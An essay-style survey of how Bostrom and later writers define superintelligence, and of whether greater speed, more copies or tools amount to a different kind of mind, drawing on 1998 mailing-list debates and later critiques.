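# Superintelligence measured against unenhanced humans: whether more speed, more minds and faster discovery amount to a different kind of intelligence

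## What Bostrom defined in 1998

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies use the word in several senses, and many of them start from a definition by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was at the London School of Economics when he wrote it. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three abilities that this had to cover: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill.

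Bostrom's 1998 paper made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, though in a 2008 postscript he put the probability of this happening by 2033 below 50%. He compared brains and computers by processing power and asked when computers would catch up. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and each synapse passes on about 100 signals a second, each carrying perhaps five bits. That makes roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by extrapolating from the retina.

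This scale matters for a claim Bostrom made the same year in a mailing-list debate. He granted that humans could in principle do whatever a superintelligence does, given enough time, but he also held that a large enough lead in processing power is best described as qualitative. The two positions may be incompatible, depending largely on what he meant by "smarter".

### The definition clause by clause

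Bostrom never put a number on "much smarter" or gave a unit for measuring smartness. His wording also varied between "drastically outperforms" in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay on what philosophers could contribute to forecasting, and "greatly outperforms" in his *FAQ* (1998), an entry on superintelligence that he posted to a mailing list that August.

"The best human brains" means the comparison is with the most capable individuals, so a machine that matched the average person would fall well short. Bostrom did not say whether those individuals could use tools or get help from others. This matters because a mathematician with a library, a computer and colleagues gets much further than the same mathematician working alone. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he fixed the date of the comparison by writing of "present-day humans", but he again did not specify what resources they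 could use. Critics have raised this objection, among others.

The phrase "practically every field" excludes specialists, such as a program that beats every chess grandmaster, however easily, but does nothing else. The word "practically" allows a few exceptions, whereas the essay had required superiority "in every way" and had also listed art and literature, qualified by "presumably". Bostrom did not explain why he kept the three abilities he did. They do exclude a very fast calculator, but two of them, wisdom and social skill, are much harder to score than a proof.

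Bostrom deliberately left open how a superintelligence is built. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. The *FAQ* entry adds a human brain with extra circuitry. A person could therefore become a superintelligence in principle, so a fair comparison has to be with unenhanced people. Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so a machine with no inner experience would qualify if it performed well enough.

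### Why a company does not count

Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition, though he granted that they can already do things no individual can. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, gives a more everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from the retail chain Target, an employee can try to stop the thief, but the company as a whole can't react any faster than that employee. Any cleverness the organisation adds comes from planners who wrote the procedures and arranged the staffing months or years earlier.

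If Bostrom had counted groups as superintelligences, someone could have replied that superintelligence was already centuries old, and the word would not have described anything new. He gave two reasons for excluding them. The weaker is that they do badly at conversation, which better organisation might change. The other, that they are not intellects, sounds more permanent, but Bostrom offered no test for what counts as an intellect, and he was happy to include an "ensemble of networked computers". Presumably the computers could give a single answer and follow a single train of thought. If so, the distinction is between tightly and loosely connected systems, which is a matter of degree.

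He seems to have added the exclusion in a later revision. Bostrom (1997), version 1.1 of the same paper, dated 10 December 1997, defines superintelligence in almost identical words and also leaves open how it is built. But it has no paragraph on companies and no remark on consciousness. The text was revised on 25 October 1998, and its later dates belong to postscripts, so the paragraph on companies probably dates from 1998.

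Another difference between the versions concerns speed more directly. In December 1997 Bostrom gave two reasons to think superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI: AIs would help to design better AIs, and engineers could copy skills from one machine to another. In the revised paper he added a third. Even with no new software, he argued, the AIs "would still get smarter if processor speed continued to increase", so he was describing an increase in speed alone as making them smarter.

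### Ultraintelligence and superhumanity

The British statistician I. J. Good had proposed a very similar definition more than thirty years before Bostrom. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1964) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Like Bostrom, he used individual humans as the standard, but he required superiority in "all" activities rather than in practically every field, and he considered only machines. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

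Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that a million times that, a "megakeynes", might not be an extravagant value for the machine. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought the machine would probably also need to be "ultraparallel" because the brain does so much in parallel.

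In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished faster thinking from other kinds of superhuman intelligence. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and he complained that much speculation about superintelligence seemed to be based on the weak kind.

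Bostrom gave nearly the same pair of ideas in his August 1998 entry:

- Weak superintelligence is what results from running a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps after copying a person's brain into a computer as an "upload". At a thousand times normal speed the upload would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period, and the world around it would seem slowed down by the same factor.
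- Strong superintelligence is faster than a human brain and also qualitatively superior to it.

He illustrated the second idea with a sped-up dog brain, as Vinge had. But he was cautious about it, writing that "some people think" there could be minds no human brain could match at any speed, and warning that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom supposed that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, and wrote that "a few more doublings" after the first would lead directly to weak superintelligence. If "a few" means three, that is sixteen times human speed after six years. The thousandfold upload of the *FAQ* needs ten doublings and Vinge's prisoner needs twenty, so one name covers very different advantages in speed.

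Weak superintelligence also fits awkwardly with the main definition. Bostrom describes a weak superintelligence as having about the same abilities as a human brain. In a 2005 postscript he called an upload on a fast computer weakly superintelligent even though it would at first be functionally identical to the original brain. If that brain belonged to an ordinary person, it is hard to see how the upload could be much smarter than the best human brains, including in wisdom and social skill, unless thinking faster is a way of being smarter. In using the term this way, Bostrom assumes that it is, at least in the weak sense. He does not settle in the 1998 texts whether this is a finding about minds or only a choice of words.

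### A yardstick that moved

Sixteen years later Bostrom loosened the definition. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, the book that carried the subject to a wide readership, asked for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The best brains had become simply "humans", and the three named abilities had dropped out of the sentence. He also replaced the pair of weak and strong with three forms:

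- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Speed superintelligence is what Bostrom earlier called weak superintelligence. The collective form is more surprising, because he excluded groups in 1998. Present-day companies still don't qualify, but now the reason is their performance. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform existing systems, which include those companies. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting machines, gives a reason to treat quality separately from the speed and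 collective forms. An AI limited to human speed by modest hardware could still be superintelligent in quality.

The human side of the comparison also changed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom drew two lines to chart how quickly a machine might improve. The "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country in 2014. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity at that date. He used "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above the civilization baseline, whereas in 1998 the phrase had meant a different quality of mind.

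More recent definitions have gone further towards groups. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a ladder of measurable levels, reserves the top one for systems that surpass ensembles of human experts working under the same constraints, price caps included. (It also asks for sustained self-improvement.) For each family of tasks the margin is

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ_Δ

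where q_A and q_H are the average quality of the machine's work and of the experts' work, and σ_Δ is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine wins a family when m reaches a threshold, for example 2. This is at last a number, but it measures how sure one can be of a lead, and the size of the lead is another matter. A machine that is better by only a tenth of that spread would reach m = 2 once the family held 400 tasks. Nobody would call that "much smarter".

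*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), instead puts a large gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. That excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and predicting protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

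The benchmark collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. Even with only ten thousand experts, the humans have 100,000 person-years of work to the machine's one year or less. Genewein and colleagues specify a date because they regard human performance as a moving target. People with good enough tools could always "win" by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. They compare an ASI with groups because one ASI might run as millions of copies at once, and they did not want to have to decide whether that counts as an individual or a group.

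The word "superintelligence" now covers very different things. A single mind well ahead of the best human in every field, with no copies and no great speed, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 definition but could easily fall between AGI and ASI by DeepMind's.

DeepMind's two terms are based on a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The scale is continuous, and no point on it marks the start of another sort of mind. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, describes the usual explanation of superintelligence similarly, as human general intelligence and then "more of the same".

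In October 1997, while still drafting his paper, Bostrom asked in a mailing-list post titled *Genius dogs* whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if it were simply sped up enough. By the next year he had a term, "weak superintelligence", that would cover such a brain. The other half of his distinction raises the harder question of whether a mind with human abilities could ever become a different kind of mind by gaining more speed, more copies of itself and a faster run of discoveries.

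## Objections to the yardstick

Critics have criticized gaps in Bostrom's comparison with "the best human brains", and some doubt that anyone can rank minds at all. Several of these objections come from a mailing-list debate in September 1998.

### A Roman examiner

In *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (1998), a post to the list, Doug Bailey imagined giving Bostrom's definition to a philosopher in Roman times and asking him to devise a test for some of the list's members. The philosopher would see them solve problems far more efficiently than he could, using the scientific method and other techniques unknown in his day. If they brought laptops, he would also see them multiply 90-digit numbers with no visible working. Bailey thought the philosopher might well conclude that he had met superintelligences.

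Bailey called this "virtual SI". He thought the hunter-gatherers of 20,000 BCE would take modern people for gods. The effect also appears over shorter spans: Einstein could draw on what earlier physicists had learned, so he managed in 1915 what perhaps only a superintelligence could have done in the 1700s. Bailey admitted that the idea was empirically weak. Still, he wondered whether people should reserve the word for something that humans could never hope to reach. (He also asked whether humans could match a superintelligence given enough time, which is a separate question.)

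Bostrom (1998) replied the same day with a distinction from psychology. Crystallised intelligence depends on a person's knowledge and conceptual tools, while fluid intelligence is closer to raw processing power. He wrote that a gifted Roman child brought into today's society would be able to do the same things as Bailey, but that no amount of education would make Bailey or Bostrom the equal of superintelligences in a future era. Modern people have about as much fluid intelligence as the Romans and seem to be ahead only in the crystallised kind, whereas a superintelligence would be ahead of us in both. Bostrom added that the distinction isn't sharp, and he allowed for the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century.

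This answers Bailey better than fixing a date would. DeepMind's benchmark of experts with 2010 technology does keep the yardstick fixed, but so would a benchmark dated to ancient Rome, and people with laptops would beat that one. Bostrom's example of the Roman child shows why beating it wouldn't count.

His reply changes the definition, though. The 1998 wording is about performance in various fields, but the reply is about whether those who are outperformed could learn to do as well, a condition Bostrom never wrote into the definition. He also had to assume the second half of his thought experiment, in which a human is educated among superintelligences, because nobody has been able to test it.

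Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for a compressor-based air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. Yudkowsky describes the gap between a human and a chimpanzee as similar but much larger. By Bostrom's test the two gaps are different, because a person from 1517 could learn the physics and a chimpanzee could not.

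Michael Lorrey took Bailey's worry further in a post included in a selection from the debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Lorrey argued that as people become more capable, they can also imagine more and still think of themselves as merely human, so the superhuman remains a horizon that nobody reaches. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might see things that way. But he thought that although the innate flexibility of the human mind had been enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, the coming change would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Like Bostrom, he relied on there being a limit to what an ordinary mind can absorb.

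### People with tools

Bailey's laptops raise another difficulty, because the machine did the multiplication. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to separate people from their tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little since people lived without technology, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate, so the difference must come from knowledge and tools. They therefore call modern humans already "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

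François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had made a related case in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". A smart human raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Similarly, he thought an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person.

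One argument for leaving tools out of the comparison is that human brains invented them. In *Superintelligence*, a short reply to a question about what will change everything, Bostrom (2009) wrote that all our inventions and theories "have gone through the birth canal of the human intellect", and that brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. This is a reason to care about brains, but it doesn't settle what the comparison should be, because people today have the tools regardless of who invented them.

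Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that if a person can use tools, so can a machine, and that the machine could have a continuous, high-bandwidth connection to its tools. A fair contest would then give both sides the same libraries, instruments and software.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who use AI, but this comparison is also flawed, because a person can always match the AI by accepting its answers. No AI, however capable, could ever outdo "people with AI", even if the people contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to granting this for chess, where they say that a human on a joint team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed and think few real-world tasks are like chess. They don't expect machines to dominate forecasting or persuasion. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can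 automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

A simple check would be to remove the person. If the AI does just as well alone, the person was supplying authority but no extra ability. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The executives would still be in charge, which matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would be odd to credit the executives with the intelligence behind the decisions.

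Comparing AI with people who use AI makes sense if the question is who will hold power. But Bostrom's definition is about intellects, so a comparison based on it must state which tools the humans can use, and those tools must not include the AI being tested.

### More than one way to be smart

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but they are dim in other ways.

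Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is nevertheless vastly better at it than Felten, because they beat him by far at each of those skills. More formally, if two minds have abilities a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, the first is smarter whenever

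aᵢ > bᵢ for every i

Nobody has to add the abilities together or measure them in the same unit. Bostrom's definition is similar, but it requires a large lead and allows a few exceptions.

A reader commenting on Felten's post said that people know which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them, and asked whether they understand intelligence equally well. They probably don't, and Bostrom's three named abilities are an incomplete list, but that doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

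Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything better than people. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs and that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no one machine beats an average human at every physical task. The prediction could be true even if "smarter" has a clear meaning. However, his examples of artificial minds were calculators and search engines, and a single large language model now handles a far wider range of tasks than either.

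Chollet tried to rule out general intelligence with mathematics. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. MIRI's reply is that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, and ours is full of them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the chance of another head is

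P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives tails a 1/6 chance. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule will move towards 7%, while the fixed rule will stay wrong. A person is more general still. If the flips run HTTHTTHTT and so on, a person would spot the pattern and predict each flip, while Laplace's rule would end up giving heads about a one-third chance every time.

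Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns. Kelly is right that a specialist can keep an advantage in its own domain, but in this example the advantage is small.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, made a related criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, and even writes differential equations for it. Processing speed and memory are quantities of this kind, but nobody knows exactly how they relate to intelligence. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and a human to be like the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but haven't taken over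 the world.

The book does use "intelligence" in at least three ways:

- the ability to perform most or all of the mental tasks that humans can
- a quantity on a single scale
- skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal

"Intelligence" can mean outperforming people at mental tasks or having more of some quantity, and switching between these meanings can hide a gap in the argument. A machine that beats people at every mental task will also beat them at designing AI, which follows from the first meaning. But the claim that its intelligence will then grow at a rate that depends on its current level needs the second meaning, because there has to be a quantity that grows.

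Rob Bensinger defended Bostrom in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), pointing out that Bostrom calls the single dimension a simplification and allows for a profile of many abilities. Bostrom also wrote that we would learn little about what an AI could do from knowing that it had an IQ of 6,455, because it might have only special tricks for solving test questions. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, in which programming ability improves itself and various reasoning abilities rise along with it.

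Whether a machine's abilities would rise together is an empirical question. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that being intelligent means having many good mental modules, with "no one place to improve it". This is a reason to doubt that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, but not a reason to reject Bostrom's definition, which only requires the finished machine to be far ahead in nearly every field, however it got there.

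A machine that is far ahead in some fields and behind in others is a harder case. By the 1998 definition it isn't a superintelligence, and Bostrom excluded companies partly on the same grounds. But he didn't explain how many exceptions are too many, or what counts as one field. If a machine leads in nine fields out of ten and fails only at social skill, someone who splits social skill into teaching, negotiating, comforting and leading could score the same machine at nine out of thirteen.

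Felten thought this mixed state might last for quite a while, with machines overtaking people in one dimension after another. Superintelligence may then have no clear arrival date, and a machine could transform mathematics or medicine well before it qualified as superintelligent. One remedy is to give some fields more weight. Bensinger notes that Bostrom expected a self-improving AI to put electrical engineering ahead of impressionist painting. The phrase "domains of interest" in the 2014 definition allows such weighting, but people would have to agree on which domains are of interest.

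### Firms, writing and money

Damien Sullivan thought much of what the mailing list was waiting for had already happened. In a post of 13 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues include in their selection, he described the market as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. People in it form large organisations for particular projects and dissolve them afterwards, as Americans did to fight the Second World War and reach the Moon. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, he wrote, but makes decisions using "superhuman levels of prior processing".

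Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments went, the singularity had already happened or was under way. He expected direct links between brains to transform the lives of individuals, but to make organisations more efficient without changing how they work. He didn't think linked minds would be free of corporate stupidity, since even single brains make slips and contradict themselves.

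Five days later Sullivan applied the idea to computer design. A brain on its own has to think up possibilities, evaluate them and remember them. Engineers had moved much of the remembering to paper and much of the evaluating to computers, which left them freer to have ideas. They were already using each generation of chips to design the next. Sullivan called the next step "obvious", presumably meaning that machines would have the ideas too, but saw no reason why progress should become explosive.

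Bostrom seems to have added his exclusion of companies six weeks after Sullivan's first post, and it may have been a reply. A company could get round Bostrom's point about conversation by appointing its best talker as spokesperson, but it would then converse only as well as that person, and the definition requires a mind much smarter than the best human. Sullivan's examples are all large projects that people could divide up and work on for years, so they don't show that a company would be any wiser, or any better at comforting a friend, than its wisest or kindest employee.

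Adding more people does not always help with a hard intellectual task. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard for many brains to work as one. But this was a single game, and there are better ways to organise a team than a vote among amateurs.

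Yudkowsky doesn't accept Bostrom's sharp distinction between intellects and groups. He thinks it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred, if it behaves coherently and pursues goals when seen from outside.

He also rejects the idea that no single agent could get much further than a civilisation that had worked hard on the same problem. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play it repeatedly with little expense or risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a similar program, AlphaZero, needed only a few hours of self-play, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Cars also improve by practising, but their developers had to expand each round cautiously because mistakes on the road can kill people.

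## Could ordinary humans do the same, given enough time?

Before he came to his Roman philosopher, Bailey asked the mailing list a more basic question. A superintelligence would presumably reach intellectual milestones sooner than people would, but could it make any discovery that even billions of people, with enough time and resources, could never make?

Bailey's example was Einstein's general theory of relativity. Suppose that in 1600 someone had put a superintelligence in a room with everything people then knew about physics, including the work of Copernicus, Tycho Brahe and Galileo. It would first have to develop calculus, the conservation of momentum and Newton's laws. Bailey thought it would probably reach relativity before 1915, when Einstein did. But humans got there too, by a longer and more tedious route, so he suggested that the machine's intelligence might be more efficient than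 ours without being more profound.

This example favours humans, because any discovery Bailey could name was one that humans had already made. It also compares one mind in a room with three centuries of scientists who built on each other's work. Bailey partly saw the problem, admitting that it would be extremely hard to identify a feat beyond human ability, since it would lie beyond anything people can imagine. Still, he could think of no insight that people wouldn't grasp with enough time and coaching. If the superintelligence explained relativity to Isaac Newton and his friends, he thought, they might call it nonsense or blasphemy, but eventually someone would "get it". He may be right, but following an explanation is much easier than coming up with the theory.

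### Simulation by hand

Bostrom replied that evening and granted Bailey most of what he wanted. His argument has five steps:

1. Whatever a superintelligence does is computable, meaning that a computer with the right program could do it.
2. People can carry out any computation by hand, one step at a time.
3. So people could simulate a superintelligence step for step.
4. So they could do everything it does, given enough time and resources.
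5. In practice, however, its processing power might be so superior, and might lead it so quickly to better heuristics and concepts, that "the least misleading way" to describe it may be as qualitatively superior.

Bostrom's last step is to recommend a choice of words. He thinks "a different kind of mind" may mislead readers less than "a very fast human" as a description of superintelligence, though he doesn't claim to have found a different kind of mind.

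Bostrom had set out the early steps more fully in *Genius dogs*, an October 1997 post. He argued there that any person of normal intelligence, with enough scrap paper, time and patience, could act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He assumed that the physicist Roger Penrose was wrong to argue that minds do things no computer can, and he disregarded the possibility that the universe holds too little matter for such a computation. His August 1998 FAQ entry includes the passage on strong superintelligence but leaves out the argument that humans could simulate one.

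For the first step he relied on Church's thesis that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following rules mechanically. The thesis covers only calculations, so extending it to everything a physical mind does requires a further assumption. That assumption holds automatically for an AI on an ordinary digital computer, because the AI is already a program. But Bostrom's definition also allows for a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, and people would have to simulate the relevant biology.

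Bostrom estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Someone who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 3.2 billion years, nearly a quarter of the age of the universe, to simulate one second of thought. With Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴, it would still take about 3 million years.

More people or faster brains would help, but not enough. If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly and never rested, they would need about 145 days to simulate one second of a human mind, using Bostrom's figure. One person whose brain ran a million times faster would need about 3,200 years. Simulating a superintelligence would presumably take more work.

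Some tasks also have deadlines. Social skill is one of the three abilities Bostrom named, and a reply in conversation is useless if it takes three billion years. Unless the rest of the world waits, people simulating a superintelligence could not do "everything" it does. Bostrom's concession applies best to work such as proofs and theories, which are just as correct however long they take.

### Whose intelligence is it?

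*Genius dogs* takes its title from a thought experiment. Someone trains twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which should take a few months, and then uploads their brains to a gigantic computer. There the dogs run up and down a virtual tape, carrying out simple instructions. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output is whatever most of the dogs do, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the instructions make up a program for general intelligence, or simulate the brain of a human genius, the dogs together will perform "amazing feats of genius".

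Bostrom called this a fun idea, but it exposes a problem with his later concession. If carrying out the steps counts as doing what a superintelligence does, then poodles can do it too, so the argument is not evidence of anything special about humans.

Hal Finney, a programmer, raised two objections. He argued that the superintelligence would be the simulated mind, and the dogs would only be running it. He also objected that Bostrom had assumed the program already existed, when the interesting question was how hard it would be to create.

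Both objections also apply to Bailey's example. A clerk in 1600 with the right program and unlimited paper could have produced general relativity, but nobody alive could have written the program for him. Bostrom guessed that a program for general intelligence might be simple enough to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the structure of a neural network and a simple learning rule. The clerk would then need less paper, but he would still have no way of finding the rule.

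Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Finney that "it's the program" that would be superintelligent, and compared Bostrom's mistake to one by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he writes answers so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man runs one without understanding Chinese. Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, made a similar point about the dogs, comparing them to neurons, which aren't intelligent individually either.

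Bailey's question doesn't depend on who is right about the Chinese room. Searle thinks that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and these critics think that the system does, but they agree that the man doesn't. A person who simulated a superintelligence by hand would likewise have its answers without its understanding. He could ask the simulated mind to explain itself, but the simulation argument gives no reason to think he could follow the explanation.

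Finney preferred to leave out the program. He wondered whether someone whose mind ran a million times faster, but who used only his own reasoning, would be a superintelligence. He didn't answer directly, but in a 1996 debate he had argued that an average person would never come up with relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. He had also proposed giving an average person some hard Mensa problems and unlimited time as a test, though he worried about cheating.

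### Fast dogs and fast insects

Bostrom also expressed the opposite intuition in his 1998 reply to Bailey, that a dog's brain won't become equivalent to a human one however much someone speeds it up. Sandberg had given a reason the year before. He distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He thought that extra speed improves only the second, so an uploaded dog would still be a dog after thousands of years.

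*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collected comments from 13 people on Vinge's ideas, some of which made the same point. The philosopher Max More noted that a very fast-thinking dog still couldn't play chess, solve differential equations or direct a film. The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko imagined that computers could already match a small insect and would have a million times more speed and memory in 40 years. He thought this would give us only "a lot of very fast insects" unless people or evolution also found better designs.

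Bostrom could believe in both genius dogs and the limits of a fast dog because the genius dogs run someone else's program, while the fast dog has to think for itself. But in his 1998 reply he held humans to a different standard, letting them follow a program while requiring the dog to think for itself. If both can follow programs, both can match a superintelligence, but if both have to think for themselves, he has given no reason to believe that humans can match one.

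Brent Allsop, another member of the list, rejected the dog example. He wrote that the molecules on the early Earth were much stupider than a dog, yet they eventually produced dogs and people through massive parallelism and vast stretches of time. He argued that a dog's DNA should count as part of its intelligence, since smarter dogs survive better, and that dogs were therefore just "a bit behind us" and could achieve everything humans have.

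Allsop is right that a mindless process can produce minds, but evolution did this by replacing brains with different ones over many generations, not by giving one brain more time to think. If dogs' descendants could do physics, they would no longer have dogs' brains. His argument is more useful as a warning about the phrase "given enough time", because almost anything can become almost anything else with enough time and no restriction on what may change.

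### A threshold of generality

If thinking faster wouldn't give a dog a human mind, it may not give a human a greater kind of mind either. That depends on what separates humans from dogs.

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that the most important recent step in evolution was general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but very limited powers of abstraction. A goldfish fails to understand us because it seems unable to understand anything abstractly, not because we are so far above it. By contrast, some quite stupid computer programs can understand most things if someone explains them in enough detail. Hanson concluded that humans could probably understand much about minds well beyond their own, and that groups could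 handle complexity that would defeat any individual.

Damien Sullivan made a similar case by comparing the difference between people and faster minds to that between an 8086 processor and a Pentium, or between 4 kilobytes of memory and 16 megabytes. He thought a qualitative difference would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that such a gap existed above us. In July 1998 Sullivan had complained that believers in superintelligence rely on the Church–Turing thesis to show that machines can think, then assume that the machines will go beyond what any Turing machine can do. But they don't need that assumption, because two computers may be able to run the same programs, yet one may finish in a second and the other may never finish in practice. Sullivan allowed that beings thinking a thousand times faster might "swamp us all".

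The physicist David Deutsch later gave the best-known version of this view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. If another mind has more speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers. Deutsch thinks that anyone who claims no amount of computing could close the gap is in effect appealing to the supernatural. Because he allows people tools, his view brings back the problem of the Chinese room. When a computer holds most of an explanation, it isn't obvious how much of the understanding is the user's.

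Even if humans crossed a threshold, there could be others above it. In his 2014 book Bostrom suggested that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that niche by getting there first. Hanson could accept this, because a species can have general intelligence even if it has only just acquired it. But Bostrom also thinks there may be mental abilities no human has. *Forms of Superintelligence* gives the example of people with congenital amusia, who can't hum or recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. Bostrom infers that ordinary human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as general intelligence. He writes that if humans gained a new set of circuits as useful as those for complex language, we would become superintelligent.

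Someone with amusia could still compare two tunes correctly, though slowly, by checking the written notes one by one. Deutsch and Hanson could similarly treat other missing talents as a loss of speed. This works for tunes because musicians have already worked out how to write them down. It is less clear that people could always find such a notation for an ability none of them had, or that the slow method would be fast enough to be useful. Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information, so people may have to calculate laboriously what a larger mind could see at once.

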